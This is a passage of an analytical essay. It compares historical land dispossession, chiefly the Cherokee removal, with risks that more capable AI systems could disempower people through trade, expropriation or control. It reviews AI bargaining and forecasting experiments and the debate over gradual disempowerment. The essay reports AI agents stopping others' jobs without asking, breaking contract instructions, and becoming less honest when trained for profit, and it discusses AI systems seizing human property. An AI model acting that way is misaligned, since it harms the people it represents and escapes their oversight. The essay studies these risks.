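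Miners can rely on this reasoning much more than landowners can, because a government that takes land can bring in its own farmers. Suppose the new farmers produce 50 a year, while the government could have collected only 40 a year from the original owners. *S* − *T* is then 60 and *S* − *s* is only 50, so even a very patient government would take everything. The owners also gain nothing by threatening to produce less.

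Rival powers protected Native nations for a time, much as one would expect from Thompson's model, but the Choctaw lost that protection once the United States was the only power left.

### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, goes further than the other two, arguing that AI systems with property of their own would respect human property even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the Constitution to divide up that wealth, and could win a war over it. He argues that they don't because everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

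Assadi's example of the consequences is Soviet Russia, which seized factories and crops and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. In an interview on episode 48 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he says industrial output fell by about 80 percent. Russia was also in a civil war, so the seizures cannot account for the whole collapse.

Filan doubted that AI systems would share this fear. If people produced nothing, the systems could agree to take property only from those who produced nothing, and any system that was still productive would feel safe. Assadi answered that a system that is useful today will one day be obsolete and will want to keep its savings. Even the most advanced systems might not take people's property, because the weaker systems they employed could become afraid and demand higher wages. This reply is reasonable if AI keeps improving and there are many systems of differing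 ability. Assadi accepts that it would fail if a single system could do everything for itself.

He guesses that the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

Assadi also argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, and Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles. The clearest exception he finds is Tasmania, where the technological gap was extreme and the two sides shared no legal system. The Cherokee are a harder case for him, because they had treaties with the United States and took their disputes to its Supreme Court. Assadi regards their removal as an irrational departure from Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which he thinks had been working.

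### The Cherokee and Georgia

The Cherokee lived in the southern Appalachians, in parts of what are now Georgia, Tennessee, Alabama and North Carolina. In a 1791 treaty they ceded some of their land, and the United States "solemnly" guaranteed them the rest. It also promised them farm tools, so that they could live by farming and herding instead of hunting.

The Cherokee ceded more land in a series of treaties up to 1819. Meanwhile, they changed much as American officials had hoped. Families began using ploughs and spinning wheels and raising cattle, and a small elite grew rich on cotton that enslaved people planted and picked. The nation began writing down its laws in 1808. By 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee, had invented a way to write the language, and in 1827 the nation adopted a constitution that resembled the American one.

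But in 1802 the federal government had also promised Georgia that it would buy out Indian title within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In return, Georgia gave up its claim to the Yazoo country in the west. In the early 1820s the Cherokee council resolved to sell no more land. After that, the government could not keep its promise to Georgia without breaking the one it had made to the Cherokee.

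In 1828 and 1829 Georgia's legislature added the Cherokee land to the state's counties, declared Cherokee law void there and barred Indians from testifying in cases involving white people. Prospectors had meanwhile found gold on the land, and thousands more rushed in. If a settler took over a Cherokee family's farm, the family could not testify against him.

Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, took Georgia's side. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 allowed him to offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the existing states, and provided money for the move. It did not authorise him to force anyone to accept.

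In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee's suit against Georgia because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. A year later, *Worcester v. Georgia* came before the court after Georgia imprisoned a missionary for living in Cherokee country without a state licence. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept the missionary in prison until the following January and meanwhile began giving Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and President Jackson did nothing to stop it.

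In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the nation's land in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. They argued that the nation would lose its land anyway and should get what it could. They had no authority to sell, and the principal chief, John Ross, and the great majority of the nation protested. The US Senate approved the treaty with exactly the number of votes it needed. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee who had stayed and sent them west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

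Writing about AI systems, Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights are worth little to a party that cannot sue over violence or theft, because offers to it then "resemble threats much more than bargains". The Cherokee's experience fits this argument well. They had a valid title, a treaty and a favourable ruling from the highest court, but no protection against the people who wanted to buy them out.

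### Did Jefferson's policy leave room for both sides?

Assadi thinks Native families who took up modern farming, as Jefferson wanted, would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. In the AXRP interview he calls the plan a "semi-coerced sale", after which the United States would have recognised the borders of the remaining land. He considers the policy economically rational, though not necessarily just.

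The Cherokee showed that a nation could prosper on much less land than it had once used. But in his 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, Jefferson described no lasting border, since he expected Native people to become citizens or move west. The promise to Georgia, also from his presidency, left no room for a Cherokee nation in the state. In 1809 he encouraged Cherokee who wanted to keep hunting to move west.

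Assadi is right that Jackson was much more willing than his predecessors to let a state ignore treaties. But the aim of ending Cherokee title in Georgia was nearly thirty years old by then.

Jefferson also wrongly expected that farming would lead the Cherokee to sell more of their forests. They became less willing to sell as they built houses, planted orchards and set up a government. His policy could benefit both sides only while Native nations wanted to sell about as much land as settlers wanted to buy, and he had no peaceful plan for a nation that decided it had sold enough.

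### Who gained from removal

Assadi thinks removal hurt the United States because nations further west learned not to trust its promises, and so they fought. In *Military-Indian Conflict*, Wooster counts more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes involving the US Army by the end of the nineteenth century, with over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing.

But some of those battles took place before 1830, and settlers and railways would have caused many of the later ones even if the Cherokee had stayed in Georgia. Native nations in the West also kept making treaties. The Blackfeet sold land at 3.4 cents an acre in 1855, seventeen years after soldiers forced the Cherokee out. They may have distrusted the United States as much as Assadi supposes, but they still could not get a high price, because they had no other buyer and their alternative to selling was getting worse.

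Removal also clearly benefited Georgians who drew a lucky ticket in the lottery, since they got farmland or a possible gold mine for very little money. Federal taxpayers covered the $5 million and the army's expenses, and soldiers and settlers in the West bore most of the harm from any loss of trust. So removal could be bad policy for the United States and still benefit the Georgians who demanded it. Whether self-interest will lead a stronger party to keep its promises therefore depends on whose interest counts, and AI systems with different owners and goals might be no more united than the Americans were.

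The case also fits poorly with the idea that taking one group's property makes other owners fear they will be next. The breach was public, yet federal land sales reached a record in 1836, the year the Senate approved the Treaty of New Echota. Easy credit drove much of that boom, so it does not prove that nobody was worried. But a white farmer in Ohio had little reason to worry, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1823 that Indian title was a lesser right than ordinary ownership, and Georgia's laws singled out Indians by name. Most voters could easily tell that they were not among the people who could lose their land.

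AI systems could draw a similar line between human property and their own. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war. He also thinks the line would be harder to draw if people and AI systems had worked in the same firms for decades, which Cherokee and white Georgians mostly had not done. This is sensible, but it means safety would depend on how mixed the two groups had become, and property rights alone would not guarantee it.

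### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney offer a more general explanation of why the United States sometimes bought land and sometimes fought for it. According to The American Conservative's summary of their model, the choice in each dispute depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons make fighting cheaper, while clear land rights that neighbouring nations recognise make negotiation cheaper.

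Suppose a valley is worth 1,000 to settlers and 400 to the nation that lives there, and a war would cost each side 200. If the settlers have a 20 percent chance of winning, their expected gain from a war is 200, which only covers the cost. They therefore can't credibly threaten war, and the nation can refuse any price below 400.

If the settlers' numbers then grow and their chance of winning rises to 90 percent, a war is worth 700 to them, so they will pay at most 300 to avoid one. The nation can expect only 40 from a war that would cost it 200, so it should accept almost any offer. Both sides still prefer a sale to a war, but the nation now gets at most 300 for a valley it would not have sold for under 400 if it could have kept it in peace.

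The two sides may still fight if no price suits both. Suppose the nation overestimates its strength and thinks it has an 85 percent chance of keeping the valley. It then values a war at 140 and won't sell for less. The two sides can still agree on a price between 140 and 300. But if the federal government sends an army and pays 180 of the 200 that a war would cost the settlers, a war becomes worth 880 to them. They will then offer at most 120, which is less than the nation will accept, so the two sides fight.

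Anderson and McChesney's data fit this pattern. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Native nations far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, and over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830. In the early years, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The Mexican War of the 1840s left the country with a standing army, which let settlers shift the cost and danger of fighting to others.

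The timing supports the theory but does not prove it, since railways also arrived and the population grew quickly in these decades. Counting treaties and battles makes the early period look more peaceful than it was, because a strong enough side can impose its terms without a battle. The Treaty of New Echota, from the 1830s, presumably counts as trade, although soldiers enforced it against people who had never agreed to it.

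Prices are better evidence on this point. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a study of the terms of American Indian treaties, concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for land. The example of the valley would lead us to expect this. A stronger party may keep trading long after it could have taken what it wanted, because trade is cheaper than war, but the weaker party gets less and less from each trade.

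Thompson cites *Raid or Trade?* among works showing that people often cooperate without a state to enforce their agreements. The paper supports that claim for the early republic, but it also describes how such cooperation broke down as one side became stronger, which makes it a less comforting guide to dealing with a superintelligence.

### One breach and the next

In the AXRP interview, Filan drew a different lesson from the Cherokee case. He suggested that a system of property rights may be hard to repair once someone has broken it. If one AI system seized human property, others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 systems each had only a 0.5 percent chance of ever starting such a seizure, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would start would be about 39 percent. With 500 systems, it would be about 92 percent.

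Assadi called this somewhat concerning but replied that AI systems might police one another, since each would lose if property became insecure. He said the United States should likewise have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the country could hardly have policed its own president. Assadi blamed a bad political system or voters with bad preferences, and conceded that property rights would not protect people from an AI system that saw them the way Jackson saw Indians.

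Events in the South fit Filan's worry quite well, because each state that went unpunished made it safer for the next to act. By early 1830 Alabama and Mississippi had followed Georgia in extending state law over Native land. The Choctaw signed a removal treaty that September, and the Creek and Chickasaw signed away their remaining eastern lands in 1832.

Policing had some chance of working, though. The Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only a few votes, after many petitions against it had arrived from the northern states. Most of the opponents lived far from Cherokee country and had no claim to its land. Assadi's AI police would have to resist a stronger temptation, because any system that could stop the seizure of human property could also take a share of it.

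## What experiments show about bargaining with unequal AI

Even if AI systems keep every promise, people could get poor prices from them, or from neighbours whose AI systems bargain better. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much a stronger system gains. Most tested AI representatives, which bargain for someone else.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company had 69 of its San Francisco employees trade their belongings through its model, Claude. Each person received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the people they represented.

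Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market was real, and participants learned which one only after they had filled in a survey. It was an all-Opus market. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them. The comparison between the two models therefore comes from the mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out.

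Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all four markets, using 782 deals. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each gap was about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimated price gaps may be somewhat too large, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding good deals to pursue. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

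Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who told their agents to do this got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle of deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people disadvantaged by a weaker model might not realise it.

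This conclusion needs more data, because the survey may have been too small to detect that people noticed. With only 28 people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, and it would have taken 20 to 8 to show a preference by the usual statistical standard. The participants also had little reason to care about a few dollars on things they wanted out of the house.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one of them asked Claude to be nice and not to haggle. They were spending money that Anthropic had given them, and anyone whose agent couldn't sell a snowboard could keep it. Someone who has to sell a house to pay a debt doesn't have that option. The experiment also can't show whether the loss on a house would still be $2.68, which would be trivial, or a fifth of the price, which could be ruinous.

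### When the stronger system did no better

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had already found a similar pattern among AI agents trading consumer goods. Larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their main set-up, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low.

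When two models came from the same company, the stronger one usually gained more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which made only $680 when they swapped roles. GPT-5.2 also took slightly longer to agree to a deal.

General ability predicted bargaining results less well when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as its rivals at finding deals with a large total surplus, but it kept only 27 percent of that surplus when selling to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent as a seller. These matches were only between the companies' best models, so they do not show that a weaker model can make up for a very large gap in ability.

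The ability to wait mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told each agent how much its profit would shrink with every round of delay. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 percent of the surplus when each round of delay cut their profit by 10 percent and the seller's by 60 percent. When those rates were reversed, buyers got about 26 percent. The difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point difference from swapping the two models. The United States had the same kind of advantage over the Choctaw, who were in debt.

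A very weak agent could get only a small share for the person it represents, or even leave them worse off than if they had not traded. In 19 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, although its instructions forbade this. The strongest models never accepted such a contract.

Better information did not reliably help AI agents either. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's. Standard theory predicts that the informed side would get most of the surplus, but with all five models it got the smaller share. With GPT-5.5 on both sides, for example, an informed seller got 41 percent and an informed buyer 33 percent.

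This happened because, in about two thirds of trials, the uninformed agent opened with a price that its opponent could not possibly accept, which pulled the later bargaining in its favour. The informed agent opened with a milder offer and then conceded more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found something similar in negotiations over several issues, where agents could work out the other side's priorities but often failed to gain from knowing them.

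A seller cannot count on this weakness lasting. When Miceli-Barone and his colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own profit, it got better deals and became less honest. A firm that buys thousands of properties would have an obvious reason to train its model the same way. But when the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the total gain from trade fell, so stronger bargainers on both sides do not necessarily leave everyone better off.

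### People against GPT-5

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had business students at the end of a negotiation course bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5. In one exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Over 68 negotiations, the students got 39.7 percent of the surplus on average and GPT-5 got 60.3 percent.

Some of this gap may come from the roles, since the students were always the sellers and never played this exercise against each other. If the buyer's role is easier, a human buyer would also have done well. Still, the students had a semester's training, which most landowners lack.

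The students did better in a second exercise, a job offer in which they played either the recruiter or the candidate. They got 53.8 percent of the surplus over 40 negotiations, too close to half to show that either side was better. GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan, and the students had just been coached for this type of negotiation. A job offer has several terms, so each side can give way on what it cares about least. Land sellers can sometimes do this too, as the leader in Maine did in 1646 when he sold a fishing weir but kept the right to take fish.

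GPT-5 is now several versions old, so these results probably understate what a current system would do. The negotiations also lasted at most six rounds. A real seller could stop, ask a lawyer or call a neighbour, unless they had signed a nondisclosure agreement, as some of the Wisconsin farmers had.

### One agent each

If everyone has an equally good agent, nobody loses out by having a weaker one, but the group may still do badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource. It compares a single agent that serves everyone with a team in which each person has their own agent. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The separate agents could message each other.

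| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

The fourth setting involved group meals and travel bookings. One person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent met it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

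Agents were less likely to act in larger teams. In the computing scenarios, 66 percent of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking. In the group bookings, agents often paid before reading a message containing someone else's request.

The ten households that sold their plots one at a time also lost as a group, but each made the best choice it had. Many of these AI agents, by contrast, failed to act or to read their messages. Better instructions can fix much of that. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book every urgent patient for the same day and to act on what relatives told them, the Opus 5 team reached 95 percent and beat the single agent. Adding an agent to lead the team also helped with the computing budget.

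Such instructions would not have saved the ten households. *Worse Together* shows that separate agents can neglect a group's interests even when no outside buyer approaches people one by one and no agent can sell something the others depend on.

### Forecasting what an asset will be worth

In all these bargaining experiments, the value of a deal to each side was fixed or followed from stated rules. The experiments measured skill at dividing a surplus, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested the effect of information about the present. None tested whether an AI system could foresee a development, such as a railway, that the seller had not thought of.

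AI systems have become very good at general forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, covers topics such as economic data, armed conflicts and political events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The human forecasts dated from 2024, which makes the comparison less certain. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, down from about 20 points a year earlier.

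Few landowners can forecast as well as a superforecaster, so these results suggest that a buyer with a good AI system could already forecast better than an ordinary seller. But a system can join ForecastBench's main ranking after 50 days, so its first scores there come from predictions a few weeks ahead, whereas land buyers profited from knowing what would happen over ten or twenty years.

Profiting from a forecast in a busy market also requires beating the market price, which already reflects what other traders expect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where the forecasters could see the going price or the crowd's estimate. Of 527 entries, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that figure. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested, though the best AI system and the superforecasters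 came close. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the figure and 68.1 with it, while answering 50 percent to every question would score 50.

Results from the stock market are similar. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade the stocks of 56 large American companies in simulations of three periods, including the crash of 2020. In 91 runs, no model earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The stocks they picked did no better than random stocks from the same industry. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two large groups of agents in real use, one of them a group of 3,505 that traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. Neither group showed any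 skill at predicting which way prices would move.

Some AI systems have done very well at trading. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's practice account gained 34.5 percent between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. But that account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gains are weak evidence of foresight in a language model. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports that one founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another said his was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so these cases do not show how common such success is.

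The stock market is also a harder test than most land sales would be, because a trader has to forecast better than thousands of well-informed competitors, while a land buyer with no rival bidders only has to forecast better than the seller. An AI system that cannot beat the stock market might still know much more than a farmer about where the next data centre will go.

There is very little direct evidence on land or buildings. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) found that language models were no more accurate at estimating house prices than ordinary statistical software, which many buyers and sellers could already use. That paper tested estimates of current value, and none of these studies tested AI predictions of what a piece of land will be worth in ten years.

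Someone deciding whether to sell also needs to know how the future depends on the decision. A family might ask what its farm will be worth if three neighbours sell, and what it will be worth if they do not. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

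Testing long-range forecasts of land values would take many years unless researchers used past sales, but models' training data covers the past. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, it ranked their movements quite accurately, with a correlation of 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance. A model that picked out the right Wisconsin farmland in a scenario set in 2023 might therefore be recalling news from its training data rather than forecasting.

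## The argument from land sales to AI trade, premise by premise

A buyer that could forecast land prices ten years ahead would get bargains, but it takes several more steps to get from bargains to disempowerment. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts are scattered across essays and forum debates, and together they make five premises:

1. AI systems, or the people they represent, will judge the future value of assets better than most owners do.
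2. People will sell to them anyway.
3. The sales will be hard to reverse.
4. People who lose their assets will lose political influence too.
5. Nothing will correct this in time.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 17 percent chance of being reached by this route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose their influence without selling anything, and much of the debate responds to that paper.

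### Owners with advisers

The best AI systems already forecast about as well as the best people on questions about the next few weeks. But owners can use AI too, and if a farmer's system forecasts as well as the buyer's, the farmer and the buyer have equal foresight. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to invest people's money for them and to tell them truthfully what is in their interests. This assumes that researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend.

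The adviser also has to be about as good as the buyer's system. In the summer 2026 contest that Wilson describes, a team of all 274 AI systems scored about 12 points a question worse than the professional forecasters, whom the ten best systems had almost matched. A buyer with one of the best systems could outclass a seller with a typical one, and Project Deal suggests that the seller might not notice. An adviser also can't supply facts that only the buyer has. The Wisconsin farmers needed to know who was buying and what their neighbours were getting, and even an excellent forecaster could only have guessed at those facts.

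### Why people would sell

An owner who suspects that the buyer knows more can wait instead of selling, but only if she can afford to. Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. If AI systems take over most work, most households will lose their main income.

Suppose a family has $300,000 in assets that return 4 percent a year, and it spends $40,000 a year. Without wages, it has to sell some of the assets every year, and after about nine years it has none left. It has to sell even if it knows the assets will multiply in value in the tenth year. To live on the returns alone, the family would need to earn over 13 percent. An AI boom might make such returns possible, and Davidson expects capital to bring in significant income, but he acknowledges that only a small fraction of people will own it.

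Other owners will sell because they get a good deal. As in the mill case, an AI-run business may be able to do far more with a site than its owner can. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that goods and services might get cheaper for a long time, with people enjoying their luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps growing. Someone who sold a field during that period might never regret it.

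Owners may also give up control while keeping legal ownership. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that companies, governments and individuals who insist on making their own decisions will lose to rivals who let AI systems decide. Giving up control in this way requires no buyer, so the land sales are a poor guide to it. It should also be easier to undo than a sale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules.

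### Getting the assets back

How hard a sale is to reverse depends on what the owner sold. Someone who sells shares can buy others next year, but a homeland has no substitute. A legislature can also tax or break up a company that has bought too much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and no realistic means of restoring it remains.

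A remedy can also disappear quickly if the buyer resells. Georgia cancelled the Yazoo sale within about a year, but by then much of the land had been resold. An AI counterparty could resell an asset in seconds.

Habit can have a similar effect. Jedlička (2026) observes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that arrangements often become hard to reverse, even if better ones exist, because people have spent money on them and coordinated around them. American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one. Once most track used that gauge, few railways could afford to use another.

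### From lost assets to lost influence

In a democracy, people who own nothing can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI systems, relies on this. It accepts that such corporations might come to control much of the economy, but argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think this power is weaker than it looks. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and eventually break down if they fail to meet basic human needs. As Duvenaud told Wiblin, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI systems can do all the work, people are no longer needed, and strikes and purchases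 lose much of their force.

The paper then traces how a loss in one area can spread to the others.

| Influence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economy on states | Lobbying, campaign donations, politicians' wish to keep their districts prosperous |
| Economy on culture | Advertising, patronage of the arts, ownership of media |
| States on the economy | Taxes, property law, rules on who may trade and which contracts courts enforce |
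| States on culture | School curricula, public funding, limits on expression |
| Culture on states | Public opinion, votes, pressure for reform |
| Culture on the economy | What people want to buy and which careers they respect |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that such links, usually thought of as checks and balances, can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, citizens come to depend on those payments while the government no longer needs their taxes. The Quapaw depended on payments in a similar way in 1824, when their annuity came late.

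Some of the evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue and need their citizens less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it misses the more useful lesson that a government can pay its citizens well and still give them little say. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

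The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America today. Many of their cultures are more vibrant than ever, with modern tools and stronger ties between nations, but they are marginal within modern states. The example is a vivid picture of where people might end up, but it is weak evidence that AI would put them in that position, because the paper does not examine how Native nations lost their influence.

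Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working. The history of the Choctaw fits this view. They paid no taxes to France or Britain, but had influence over both as long as those empires wanted their trade and warriors.

### Does anyone have to conspire?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He expects that many people will own AI systems and that these systems will check one another. He sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against humanity. He points out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that this hardly ever happens.

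Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't need collusion, because competition alone would push each owner to hand over control. The land sales partly support him. Land speculators competed and often went bankrupt, and Native nations still lost their land. But the single-buyer rule kept that competition from raising the prices Native sellers got. Competition among AI systems could therefore raise the price sellers get without protecting their influence afterwards.

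Davidson has a different objection, which accepts that most people could lose their influence but asks how the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would lose theirs. There are only a few dozen of them, so they could coordinate, and well-aligned AI systems would warn them of the danger. He guesses that an outcome where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

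Kulveit answered in a forum exchange that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another participant objected that British kings did not lose their power peacefully, since one was executed and another deposed. On that reading, the monarchy is an example of a violent takeover followed by prudent concessions.

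### Aristocrats who kept their land

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the decline of another old elite, Europe's landowning aristocrats, to argue that owning capital will not keep humans in charge. Before the Industrial Revolution, they held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. Industry needed enormous investment, so they should have been in a perfect position to profit, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

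Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and might change again, from today's companies to computing power or forms of property nobody has thought of yet. People who try to buy a small share of everything through an index fund would mostly own large existing companies, while the fastest growth often happens in new private ones. Managers also know much more about a company than its shareholders do, so people might own AI-run businesses on paper without controlling them.

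Owners also lose value to users by charging too little rent, much as owners in the railway case lost it by selling too cheaply. A feudal lord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus. A landlord renting a site to a factory had no idea what the factory would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain and could invest it. Someone who rents out computing power to an AI-run business might be just as ignorant of what the business will earn.

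Small losses compound over repeated rounds of growth. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round, half of it is gone after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, less than 1 percent is left after seven. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value even today.

A falling share need not make anyone poorer, and Millidge expects that most people would live better than they do now. Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and people's share of it falls by a tenth with each doubling. They end up with about 35 percent of an economy 1,024 times as large, so they are about 357 times as rich. But if the price of land has risen as fast as the economy, their money buys only about a third as much land as before. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects the dangerous phase to come when land or energy becomes scarce again and people have to compete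 with machines for it.

The history of the aristocrats complicates the argument from land sales. They lost influence even though many of them kept their land, so refusing to sell may not protect anyone.

Several readers disputed the history. Some pointed out that heirs of noble families are still rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. One reader assumed that landed families made up 1 percent of Europe's population in the 1700s. If even a tenth of that share remained, Britain would have about 68,000 such people today, far more than its roughly 1,500 nobles. But this compares landowners with title-holders, and Britain had only a few hundred peers in 1707. Nobody in the discussion had figures for what happened to a typical landed family.

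Davidson's reply to Millidge is stronger. Good AI advisers could find the new investments that an index fund misses. AI systems also start out owning nothing, and competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy kept their own profits, whereas an AI representative passes its profits on to a person, so value lost by one owner would go to another. Millidge's argument therefore works only if the counterparties are AIs that trade for themselves, or companies that in practice answer to nobody. Some companies do earn more than their costs and keep growing despite competition, so this isn't impossible.

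A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that advice is useless if the law keeps people out of the best investments. Most Americans and Canadians, for example, had no legal way to buy shares in the leading private AI companies. This partly changed in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each and raised over $93 billion, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But earlier investors had already had years of growth. Another participant pointed out that such rules exclude AI systems at least as effectively as they exclude people, so they favour well-connected humans.

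### Whether people would stop it

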